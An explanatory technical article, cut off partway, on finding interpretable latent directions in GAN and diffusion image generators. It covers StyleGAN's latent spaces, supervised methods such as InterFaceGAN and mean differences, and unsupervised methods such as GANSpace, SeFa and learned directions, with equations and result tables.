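# Interpretable Latent Directions in Generative Image Models: GANs and Diffusion Models

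## What is a latent direction, and where in an image generator does it lie?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. A latent direction is a fixed vector that changes the picture in a consistent way when added to the code. One direction turns a head to the left, another ages a face, and another adds evening light to a bedroom. Similar controls exist deeper in the network, in its activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

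The classic findings about latent directions come from generative adversarial networks (GANs) built between about 2015 and 2021. Most leading open image generators are now diffusion or flow transformers, which refine noise into a picture step by step.

### How a GAN makes a picture from a vector

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. The paper likens G to counterfeiters and D to the police. Both networks train on one quantity:

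V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x runs over real images, z runs over random vectors, and E means the average. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it. In theory, given unlimited capacity, training ends when G's images have the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs 1/2 for every image.

After training, only G matters, a fixed function from vectors to images. V has no term for pose or age, so any order in the code is a by-product of learning to make convincing pictures. Some order does appear. The survey *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that nearby codes give similar images, and the 2014 paper already showed handwritten digits morphing from one numeral into another along a straight line in z-space.

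### StyleGAN and its four latent spaces

Older GANs feed the latent code z only into the first layer. StyleGAN, the generator introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), instead starts every image from the same learned block of numbers, a 4 × 4 grid with 512 channels. The code affects the image only by adjusting the feature maps, which are the grids of activations that each convolutional layer produces, one per channel.

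It gets there in stages. A random vector z of 512 numbers, a point in the input space Z, passes through a mapping network of eight layers and comes out as w, another 512 numbers, in the intermediate space W. Each of the generator's 18 layers then applies its own affine transformation to w (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) to get that layer's styles. In the original StyleGAN the styles act on each feature map x_i like this:

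AdaIN(x_i, y) = y_s,i · (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

The layer first normalises the map to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies it by one style number and adds another. The next layer normalises again, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it. This ties styles to particular scales in the picture. When Karras and his co-authors copied only the coarsest styles (grids of 4 to 8 pixels a side) from one face to another, the second face took on the pose, face shape and eyeglasses of the first. The middle styles (16 to 32 pixels) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The finest styles transferred mainly the colour scheme and microstructure.

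The successor, StyleGAN2, has one style number per channel, which rescales the convolution's weights. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the space of all these numbers StyleSpace, or S. In a 1,024-pixel model, 6,048 of them act on feature maps and 3,040 on the small layers that convert feature maps into red, green and blue. They found that changing the 3,040 affected only colour. In another space, W+, every layer receives its own w, which lets people mix styles or fit a real photograph more closely.

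| Space | What a point in it is | Numbers in a 1,024-pixel StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate W vector for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S | one style value for each channel | 9,088 |

The transformations from W to S are affine, so a straight step in W is also a straight step in S, and it shifts channels in many layers at once. Because W has only 512 dimensions and S has 9,088, many directions in S do not correspond to any direction in W.

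### The edit, and what "disentangled" means

Nearly every experiment on latent directions comes down to one line:

x' = G(w + αn)

The direction is the vector n, which has as many entries as w and which experimenters usually scale to length one. The size of α sets how far to move along n, and its sign sets which way. If a positive α widens a smile, a negative α should reduce it, and α = 0 gives back the original image. The same formula works with z, s or an activation in place of w. To edit a photograph, one first searches for a code whose image matches it, then moves along n from that code. The search is the "inversion" in the survey's title.

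The vector n does not depend on w, so it is supposed to make the same change to every face. This holds exactly for a single affine layer. As Xia and colleagues set out, if a layer computes Aw + b, adding αn to w changes its output by αAn, whatever the value of w. The layers after it are not linear, so the effect on the finished image may differ from one image to the next and has to be measured.

An edit may also change more than the editor wanted. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of turning hair grey, using step sizes that changed a grey-hair classifier's score by the same amount. A direction in W, found by an earlier method that used a classifier, also added wrinkles. Another, found by a method that needs no labels, aged the rest of the face. Changing a single number in S appeared to affect only the hair, though Wu and colleagues, who proposed this third method, judged the result by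 eye. A control that changes one attribute without affecting others, as the third seems to, is called disentangled, while the first two are entangled. Disentanglement is a matter of degree, and researchers have devised several scores to measure it.

W should offer more disentangled controls than Z. Karras and colleagues explain why with the example of a training set that contains no long-haired men. Random vectors z come from a fixed distribution, and the generator must produce each combination of features about as often as it appears in the training data, so Z cannot have an unused region for long-haired men. The mapping from Z to images curves as a result, and moving along a straight line in Z that lengthens the hair may also change how masculine the face looks. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave that region unused and keep hair length and masculinity on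 straight lines. Karras and colleagues do not prove that training will do this, but they argue that realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code.

### Units and style channels are directions too

Some researchers look for single components of the network instead of directions. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls each channel of a convolutional layer a unit. Each unit outputs one map of activations, usually at a lower resolution than the image.

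In a layer with 512 units, the activations at any one location in the image form a vector of 512 numbers. Raising the third unit by α means adding α times (0, 0, 1, 0, …, 0) to that vector, so a unit is also a direction, along a single coordinate axis. In the same way, a style channel, which is one number in S, corresponds to an axis of S. A general direction such as (0.6, 0, −0.8, …) mixes several axes. Searching for meaningful units is therefore a search for meaningful directions that also assumes the things people can name line up with the network's axes.

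A unit has a separate activation at each location, so an experimenter can change it in one corner of the scene to try to add a tree there. A style channel instead scales a whole feature map at once, though its effect can still be local if that map is active only around, say, the mouth.

Experiments on units often use ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero, or insertion, which sets it to a high constant k. In the edit formula, both are steps along the unit's axis, with a size that depends on the unit's current activation r. The step is −r for ablation and k − r for insertion.

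### Reading an attribute and changing it

Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's activations must contain enough information to predict whether the finished picture will contain a tree, since the later layers build the entire picture from those activations. The remaining questions are how the network encodes this information, and whether the part of the activations that correlates with trees also causes them to appear.

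The test of correlation enlarges a unit's map to the size of the image and keeps the area where the unit is strongly active. It then compares this area with the one that a separate segmentation network labels as a given object, such as a table. The score is intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. In a GAN for dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, across different colours, materials and viewpoints. But 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables, and the score doesn't measure which of them the generator relies on. A unit that tracked the chairs around a table might score fairly well without helping to draw the table.

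To find out, one has to intervene. Split the layer's activations r into a chosen set of units U and everything else, and let f stand for the remaining layers:

- original image: x = f(r_U, r_rest)
- with U ablated: x_a = f(0, r_rest)
- with U inserted: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

Bau and colleagues say that a set of units U causes an object if the object appears when U is switched on (image x_i) and disappears when U is switched off (image x_a). Directions in a latent space also need to be tested by intervention. A classifier may predict age from w almost perfectly, but this only shows that w contains information about age. The edited image G(w + αn) shows whether moving along n changes the apparent age, and what else it changes.

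Interventions are the stronger evidence, but researchers usually measure their effects with another network, a classifier or a segmenter, whose mistakes affect the measurement. A large enough intervention also moves the activations to values that the generator never produces by itself. If the image then becomes distorted, that is little evidence of how the network normally works.

### Where is the latent space of a diffusion model?

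A GAN generates an image from a short vector, so the space of those vectors is the obvious place to look for latent directions. Diffusion models have no equally obvious place.

In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made work for high-quality images, training takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

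x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t falls from almost one to almost zero as t grows, so x₁ is nearly the clean picture and x₁₀₀₀ is nearly pure noise. The network takes x_t and t as input and learns to predict ε, with squared error as its loss. Generation starts from pure noise and works backward through the 1,000 steps. At each step, the sampler runs the same network, subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and feeds the result into the next step.

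That network was a U-Net, a convolutional network whose first half shrinks the feature maps and whose second half expands them again. Skip connections carry maps directly from the first half to the second. The middle layer, where the maps are smallest, is called the bottleneck.

Most newer models have no single narrow layer. Peebles and Xie, in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and found that image quality did not suffer. The diffusion transformer works on a compressed version of the picture. In an example from the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a separate network called an autoencoder reduces a 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid with four channels. The transformer cuts this grid into small patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token,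 and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks, where each token can use information from all the others. A last step puts the patches back together. The number of tokens stays the same from block to block, and no layer is clearly narrower than the rest.

*oboro* (2025), which presents a transformer of this kind, reports that U-Nets were the mainstream choice until about 2023, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and that Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (May 2025) states that transformers have replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models.

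The term "latent space" can mislead here. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, observes that nearly all large image and video generators now work "in the latent space", meaning the compressed picture. That grid is still laid out like an image, patch by patch, so it is not a counterpart of W.

In a diffusion model, the closest thing to a GAN's z is the starting noise. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) explains that the DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the image, and moving gradually from one noise sample to another changes the image gradually. However, the starting noise is an unwieldy code because, in a model that works directly on pixels, it has as many numbers as the image. A 256-pixel colour image has 196,608, compared with 512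 in W. With the 2020 sampler, the starting noise does not fully determine the image, because fresh noise at every step also contributes.

A latent direction can also lie in a network's activations. The h-space consists of the U-Net's bottleneck activations over all the denoising steps. Kwon and colleagues proposed it together with an asymmetric way of editing those steps, and Haas and colleagues studied it further. An edit has the form h_t + γv_t, where γ plays the role of α, so a direction is a series of vectors, one for each denoising step. The h-space also leaves part of the image undetermined. When Haas and colleagues exchanged the bottleneck activations of two portraits and kept the noise fixed, the portraits swapped high-level features such as gender but kept their backgrounds. In a transformer, the experimenter has to choose which block, and possibly which tokens, to add a vector to.

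A text-to-image model also takes a text embedding as input. This is a set of vectors that an encoder computes from the prompt, and the denoising network uses it at every step. Adding a direction to the embedding changes the description the model works from, while the noise still determines which of the many images that fit the description the model generates.

Finally, a direction can lie in the model's weights rather than in the noise, the activations or the prompt. If θ is the weights and Δθ is a small change learned by fine-tuning, then θ + αΔθ is a step along a direction in weight space. A LoRA is a low-rank change of this kind. It takes little memory, the user can scale it up or down by changing α, and it affects every image the model generates while it is switched on.

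With so many candidate spaces, researchers took some time to agree on where to search. In July 2024, *ColorwAI*, a paper on generating colour variants of textile designs, still described the existence of a suitable semantic latent space in diffusion models as "under discussion".

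## How is a direction for a named attribute such as age or pose found?

The simplest way to find a direction in a GAN is to average some codes whose images show an attribute, then subtract the average of some codes whose images lack it. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) did this in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* with DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image. They trained the face version on roughly 350,000 faces cropped from photographs on the web.

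They took the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest neighbour is "queen". With faces, the sum was:

z_new = mean(smiling woman) − mean(neutral woman) + mean(neutral man)

The generator turned z_new into a smiling man, and adding a little random noise to z_new gave eight more. The same sum done on pixels produced only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. The first two terms of the sum make up a direction n for smiling, so G(z_new) is the edit G(z + αn) with α = 1.

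Each average used three images, so nine images were enough for one result. With a single image per concept, the results were unstable. Radford and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that subtracting one code from another captures differences in hair, lighting and head angle as well as the smile. Averaging three codes cuts this unrelated variation to about 58% (one over the square root of three).

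The other likely reason is the length of the combined code. Suppose every entry of a code varies independently with variance 1. Adding two single codes and subtracting a third gives entries with variance 3, so the result is about 1.7 times as long as a normal code, and codes that long almost never occur in training. If each of the three is instead an average of three codes, its entries have variance 1/3, and the combination has variance 1 again. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, points out that random codes of 100 numbers nearly all have a length close to 10, while the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7. He advises against generating images from such improbable codes.

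Radford and colleagues found a direction for pose in the same way. They built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right, and moving random codes along it reliably turned the heads. Their evidence for all this is a set of example pictures, and they don't report how often the arithmetic failed. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smiling-man sum on Progressive GAN, a later generator that makes much sharper images, and did a similar one for brown, curly hair, but again judged the results by eye. These demonstrations show that such directions exist but give little evidence about what else the directions change.

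### Averaging over a labelled dataset

White used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled for attributes such as smiling, and models with an encoder that turns a photograph into a code. He computed a smile vector by subtracting the mean code of the other faces from the mean code of the smiling faces. Averaging over thousands of labelled photographs removes most of the unrelated variation.

Larger samples do not remove variation that goes together with the smile. When White took smiles away with this vector, the faces also became more masculine. His counts for CelebA make it possible to see roughly how much. Men are 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. Suppose, as a simplification, that smiling adds a fixed vector s to a code and being male adds a fixed vector m. The difference of the two means is then

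s + (0.35 − 0.48)m = s − 0.13m

Subtracting this vector to remove a smile also adds 0.13m. To correct this, White repeated images from the under-represented combinations until men made up the same share of both groups. The m term then cancelled, and the unwanted change disappeared from his examples. He used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth, even though three quarters of the smiling faces in CelebA have open mouths.

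Balancing requires a label for the unwanted attribute. White also computed a vector for blur, hoping to sharpen images by subtracting it, but this brightened them too. He concluded that the people who labelled CelebA tended to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he could not balance it. Instead he blurred a set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions, and took the difference between their mean encodings. The two groups differed only in blur, and the resulting vector sharpened images without brightening them. This method works only for changes that a program can make to a photograph, which rules out age and most other attributes people want to edit in a face.

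### InterFaceGAN: fitting a boundary

Instead of subtracting means, one can train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of codes apart. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) did this with codes inferred from labelled photographs, and balanced the groups for smiling and for gender. The best-known version is the method of Shen and colleagues, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), which labels the generator's own images and so needs no encoder. It works as follows:

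1. Train an image classifier on labelled photographs, usually CelebA, to score faces for smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and pose.
2. Sample a large number of random codes, generate their images, and let the classifier score every image.
3. For each attribute, keep the codes whose images received a confident score and discard the doubtful ones.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to the codes that remain.
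5. Use the normal of its boundary as the direction.

The support vector machine in step 4 computes a score f(z) = nᵀz + b for each code z, where n has length one. If the attribute is age, codes with a positive score count as old and codes with a negative score count as young. The codes with f(z) = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the latent space in two. Many hyperplanes may separate the examples, and the support vector machine finds the one with the widest gap between the groups, while allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side. The vector n is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so the shortest path from any code to the boundary runs parallel to n. Moving from z to z + αn raises f by α.

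Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, rebuilt this procedure because the classifier behind the original directions was not public. They generated a million images with a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ and 500,000 with a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, another set of portraits. They discarded every image whose score had a confidence below 0.9, and then needed only 1,000 codes to fit a direction. Each code has 512 numbers in both models.

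The method assumes that a single flat boundary can separate images with an attribute from those without it. White's results partly support this. He classified real CelebA faces by taking the dot product of their codes with an attribute vector, which amounts to sorting them with a flat boundary. In a GAN with an encoder, this was right about gender for 80% of faces and about smiling for 68%, compared with about 58% and 52% for always guessing the more common answer. In a variational autoencoder, a different type of generator, it was right about smiling for 87%, so how well a flat boundary captures an attribute depends on the model. Some of his higher scores, such as 98% for baldness, mean less, because always answering "not bald" would also score well.

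Step 3 also makes the boundary look more accurate than it is, because discarding doubtful images removes the faces that are hardest to sort, such as middle-aged faces and half-smiles. If the doubtful images lie near the boundary, accuracy must be higher on the confident examples than on random codes. This may not matter much for editing, which needs a direction of change, not a correct label for every face.

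### When the eyeglasses direction also changes gender

Doubinsky and colleagues tested the directions by moving 2,000 codes a fixed distance along each one and scoring the images before and after. In Progressive GAN, the direction for eyeglasses raised the glasses score by 0.39 on average, but it also raised the score for male by 0.34 and made the faces look older. The direction for age was worse, changing the gender score by 0.31 and the age score by only 0.15. Smile was nearly independent of the other attributes. The examples were at least partly the cause, since most of the generated faces with glasses were old men and most of those without were young women.

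InterFaceGAN's remedy is called conditional manipulation. Let n₁ be the normal for the attribute to change, and n₂ the normal for the attribute to protect. The corrected direction is

p = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

The dot product n₁ᵀn₂ is the cosine of the angle between the two normals. It measures how far a step along n₁ also moves along n₂, and the formula subtracts that movement.

If two normals have a cosine of 0.5, for example n₂ = (1, 0) and n₁ = (0.5, 0.87), a unit step along n₁ moves one unit on the first attribute and half a unit on the second. The corrected direction is p = (0, 0.87), which has no component along n₂. Rescaling it to length one gives (0, 1). The dot product of this vector with n₁ is 0.87, so each step makes 87% of the original progress on the first attribute, and a step 15% longer makes up the difference.

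Projection leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the direction's original length, where c is the cosine between the two normals. At a cosine of 0.9 this is 44%, and when the normals coincide nothing is left. Protecting several attributes requires projecting out all of their normals together. Subtracting them one after another fails unless they are at right angles to each other, because removing one normal can bring back part of another removed earlier.

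The projection comes with an exact guarantee about the second boundary. Since n₂ᵀp = 0,

f₂(z + αp) = n₂ᵀz + αn₂ᵀp + b₂ = f₂(z)

Moving a code along p doesn't change its distance from the second boundary, so the code never crosses that boundary. If the second attribute is gender, the linear classifier in latent space assigns the same gender to every image along the path.

That statement is about f₂, which is only a linear approximation to gender, fitted to a limited number of codes with imperfect labels. Two codes at the same distance from the boundary can produce faces whose apparent gender differs considerably, because the generator is not linear and because apparent gender may also vary along directions other than n₂. In the re-run on Progressive GAN, Doubinsky and colleagues projected the other three attributes out of the glasses direction, and it still raised the male score by 0.10.

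A difference in side effects also suggests that the angle between two normals does not fully determine how an edit changes the picture. The cosine is the same whichever attribute comes first, but before projection, the glasses direction changed gender by 0.34, while the gender direction changed glasses by only 0.09. Perhaps most faces without glasses are so far from the glasses boundary that a small move toward it has no visible effect.

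### Correcting the sample instead of the direction

Doubinsky and colleagues propose fixing the problem before looking for the direction, much as White had done. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 possible combinations, such as a young smiling woman with glasses. They drew about the same number of codes from each combination, so that people with and without glasses had the same mix of ages, genders and smiles.

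They also dropped the support vector machine and subtracted the mean of one group from the mean of the other. The two methods are related, because a machine set to prefer a very wide margin has a normal that points along the line between the two means. On balanced samples, wider margins tended to give cleaner edits, and the difference of means gave cleaner edits still. The subtraction that Radford and colleagues did with three images per group is therefore a competitive method, provided someone chooses the groups carefully.

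These are the average changes in score for two directions in Progressive GAN. A positive number means more glasses, more male, more smiling or younger, depending on the attribute.

| Direction | Method | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Glasses | with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Glasses | balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
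| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Age | with projection | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| Age | balanced sample | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

Projection weakened the glasses edit by almost a third, so it is fairer to compare the side effect with the intended effect. The change in gender was 87% of the change in glasses at first, 37% after projection and 22% with a balanced sample. For age, both remedies reduced the side effect considerably, but the gender score still changed nearly as much as the age score, so neither remedy gave a direction for age alone in this model.

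Some combinations of attributes rarely appear in generated images, so Doubinsky and colleagues had to generate a million images to obtain 1,000 usable codes for a balanced set. Each additional attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes would produce 1,024.

The choice of generator and latent space mattered as well. StyleGAN's directions in Z were less entangled than Progressive GAN's, which Doubinsky and colleagues put down to its larger and less correlated training set. In W, for the 1,024-pixel model, the plain InterFaceGAN directions were already good and needed no projection. In a 256-pixel StyleGAN, W was less well separated and balancing improved the results significantly, so it is not safe to assume that any W will do. (The comparison with single style channels belongs to a later section.)

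### Dependence on the classifier and on the list of attributes

A direction found this way depends on what the classifier has learned to label "old" or "smiling", so it can inherit the classifier's biases. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) acknowledges the same problem in its experiment, which swapped mouths between generated faces to equalise how often men and women smiled. An attribute detector chose the swaps, so any bias in the detector would remain in the corrected images. White's blur vector shows that the bias can start earlier, with the people who wrote the labels.

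The tests have a related weakness, because Doubinsky and colleagues used the same classifiers to label the codes and to score the edited images. If such a classifier partly relied on grey hair to predict age, the direction would add grey hair and the test would count that as success. Scores from people, or from a second classifier trained on different labels, would be a better test.

Projection and balancing can also protect only the listed attributes. In *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications*, Marriott, Madiouni and colleagues (2020) tested an unlisted one, whether an edited face still looks like the same person. They took 1,000 random codes for Progressive GAN and made ten versions of each by moving random distances along InterFaceGAN's directions for pose, smile and eyewear, with the eyewear direction already corrected for gender. A face recognition network then compared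 the versions.

It failed to match 10.5% of the pairs that should have shown one person, against about 0.3% for pairs of real police photographs. Heads were turned less in the edited images than in the police photographs, and the edited images also differed less from one another by a standard measure of visual similarity, so larger changes in the picture cannot explain the gap. With wider variation in pose, the failure rate rose to 27.5%. For images from a GAN that Marriott and colleagues trained with an explicit penalty for changing identity, the failure rate under the narrower range of poses was 2.5%, still well above the rate for real photographs.

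Identity is hard to add to the list because it is not a yes-or-no attribute with a boundary. Attributes that nobody has labelled are also hard to add. Someone who wants a direction for a new attribute must first think of the attribute and then obtain a classifier for it. Wu and colleagues described the alternatives available in 2020 as hardly more convenient. These required either a large set of paired examples or a person to look through many candidate directions and work out what each one does.

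## Can directions be found without naming the attribute first?

With unsupervised methods, researchers find directions first and name them later. These methods need no labels or classifiers, but they need some other computable rule for choosing among infinitely many directions, because a random direction is rarely useful. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) shows that, in a GAN for handwritten digits, moving a code in a random direction typically changes several features of the digit at once. Researchers have chosen directions by how widely the codes vary along them, how strongly a layer responds to them, and how easily another network can recognise their effects.

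### GANSpace: where the codes vary most

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, look for the directions along which a generator's codes are most spread out. Z has no such directions, because random codes spread equally in all of them. In W, the mapping network has stretched the cloud of codes in some directions and squeezed it in others. To measure this in StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues draw a million random codes, compute w for each, and apply principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the vector v of length one that maximises the variance of the codes along it:

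vᵀCv, where C is the average of (w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ and μ is the mean of w

Each later component, up to the 512th, maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The whole computation takes about two minutes on a desktop computer.

They also applied the method to BigGAN, a generator that takes a category, such as "husky", along with a random code z. BigGAN has no W, so they run PCA on the activations of an early layer and then look for the matching direction in z. Each sampled code z_j has a coordinate x_j along the chosen component, and they find the vector u that minimises Σ‖u·x_j − z_j‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

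u = Σ x_j z_j / Σ x_j²

The calculation adds codes with a positive x_j and subtracts codes with a negative x_j, so it resembles the difference of means from the previous section, with the principal component in place of the labels.

Härkönen and colleagues tested the ordering on a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. When they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomized the other 504, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same while its coat and the background varied. The reverse happened when they randomized the first eight and fixed the rest. Eight random directions did not separate these attributes in this way. In all the generators they tried, large changes in viewpoint and layout were confined to about the first 20 components, and later components changed appearance and detail.

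Single components often mix attributes. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first component changed gender fairly cleanly, but the second both turned the head and changed gender. PCA makes this mixing likely. For example, if two attributes lie along perpendicular axes of W, each with variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.1, their covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Its first eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of the two attributes.

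*GANSpace* remedies this by applying a component to only some layers, which amounts to an edit in W+. The second component gave a purer head rotation when restricted to the first three layers. The fifth changed lighting, age and hairstyle, but only lighting when restricted to later layers. The eleventh changed hair colour when applied to two layers. BigGAN wasn't built for layer-wise edits, but it also passes the latent code to its later layers, so Härkönen and colleagues could change the code for only some layers. They found controls for foliage, clouds and time of day, as well as a zoom component, computed on huskies, that worked on every other category they tested.

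Some attributes still changed together after this treatment. Making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that the training photographs are responsible, since advertisements tend to show sports cars on open roads. They found the edits by hand, using sliders, and judged them by eye. Some of their directions looked almost identical to those from supervised methods, but overall theirs seemed slightly more entangled.

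### SeFa: what a layer amplifies most

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, skip the sampling and compute directions from the generator's weights. Their method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), starts from a layer that computes y = Az + b. A step αn shifts the output of such a layer by αAn, as in the first section. If An is zero, the step has no effect on the picture, so Shen and Zhou look for the n that makes An as long as possible:

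maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

The constraint is necessary because otherwise a longer n would always do better. A Lagrange multiplier λ brings it into the objective:

L = nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For k directions, Shen and Zhou take the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, which are perpendicular to one another.

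As an example, let A have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Then AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5:

| Step of length one | An | Size of the change, ‖An‖ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| n₁ = (0.71, 0.71) | (2.1, 6.4) | √45 ≈ 6.7 |
| n₂ = (0.71, −0.71) | (2.1, −0.7) | √5 ≈ 2.2 |

Changing either coordinate alone moves the output by 5. Changing both together moves it further, so SeFa ranks n₁ first.

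In Progressive GAN, A is the matrix that turns z into the first feature map. In StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou stack the matrices that turn w into styles, either for all layers or for a chosen range, and the computation takes less than a second. In a StyleGAN for cars, directions from early layers tended to rotate the car, those from middle layers changed its shape, and those from late layers changed its colour. In Progressive GAN, SeFa also found directions for brightness and for several hairstyles, for which classifiers are hard to obtain. (Another closed-form method, for camera movements such as zoom, belongs to a later section.)

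Ten annotators looked at the top 50 directions from each range of layers. For street scenes, 9 directions from the earliest layers visibly changed the picture, and all 9 changes were meaningful. In the late layers, 36 directions made visible changes, but only 15 made meaningful ones. (The paper's caption reverses these two counts, probably by mistake, since that would make more directions meaningful than visible.) For churches, 48 of the 50 late-layer directions were meaningful.

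Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on Progressive GAN, using an attribute classifier. The two were about equally good at changing pose. SeFa's gender direction raised the gender score by 0.55 but also raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.59 and 0.20 for InterFaceGAN. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou explain that adding glasses isn't a large variation, so it doesn't meet SeFa's objective.

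SeFa and GANSpace are closer than they look. Suppose the entries of z are independent with variance one, as in most GANs. The output y = Az + b then has covariance AAᵀ, so a principal component v of y satisfies AAᵀv = λv. The regression that GANSpace uses to map v back to the code gives a multiple of Aᵀv, and

AᵀA(Aᵀv) = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) = λAᵀv

This makes Aᵀv an eigenvector of AᵀA, which is what SeFa computes. The two methods therefore find the same directions when applied to the same first linear layer, apart from sampling error. *OptGAN* (2022) argues more loosely that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights. The methods differ in StyleGAN because GANSpace considers only how w is distributed, while SeFa considers only how strongly later layers respond to w. In Shen and Zhou's test on a StyleGAN for faces, people preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time and GANSpace's 41%.

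### Voynov and Babenko: what another network can recognise

Voynov and Babenko learn their directions by training. They start with K directions n₁, …, n_K and a second network, the reconstructor. At each training step they draw a code z, choose one direction n_k at random, and move the code by a random distance ε between −6 and 6. The reconstructor receives the two images G(z) and G(z + εn_k) and has to predict which direction was used and how far the code moved. The generator stays fixed, while the directions and the reconstructor change together to minimise the average of

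cross-entropy(k, predicted k) + 0.25 · |ε − predicted ε|

The first term favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. If two directions both changed colour and size, the reconstructor would confuse them, so training should push them towards separate changes. In the digit GAN, one direction changed both the numeral and its thickness at first, but only the thickness by the end of training.

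Voynov and Babenko had to block shortcuts in the objective. A direction that turns every image into the same picture is very easy to recognise, and such directions appeared when they removed the second term. They also had to fix the length of the directions, which otherwise grew until all the shifted images looked almost alike. In BigGAN, using only 15 directions also made the reconstructor's task too easy. People found 30% of them interpretable, compared with 69% when there were 120.

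The best-known result is a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. Other directions zoom, shift the object, blur the background or change the lighting. Voynov and Babenko used the white areas as labels, with no manual annotation, to train a segmentation network that separates objects from backgrounds. On a standard test of real photographs, the network was competitive with other methods that used only category labels. In pictures without a clear foreground object, such as coral reefs, the background-whitening direction erased the whole image.

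Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged the directions. Each looked at what a direction did to ten codes and counted it as interpretable if it consistently changed one thing that was easy to name. In each cell below, the first number is how often the reconstructor identified the direction correctly, and the second is the share of positive judgements.

| Generator | Random directions | Coordinate axes of Z | Learned directions |
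|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% / 6% | 48% / 0% | 88% / 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% / 0% | 89% / 0% | 99% / 26% |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 60% / 29% | 82% / 22% | 90% / 30% |
| BigGAN | 76% / 19% | 66% / 66% | 85% / 69% |

The learned directions were much better than the alternatives for digits and anime faces. For Progressive GAN they were hardly better than random directions, and for BigGAN hardly better than the coordinate axes. The generator may respond differently to the axes of Z than to other directions, even though random codes spread equally in all of them. Some versions of BigGAN send separate parts of the code to separate layers, which could explain why single coordinates there have distinct effects.

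Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, use a similar idea without a reconstructor. They apply K edits to each code in a batch and record how each edit changes the activations of a chosen layer:

change = (activations after the edit) − (activations before it)

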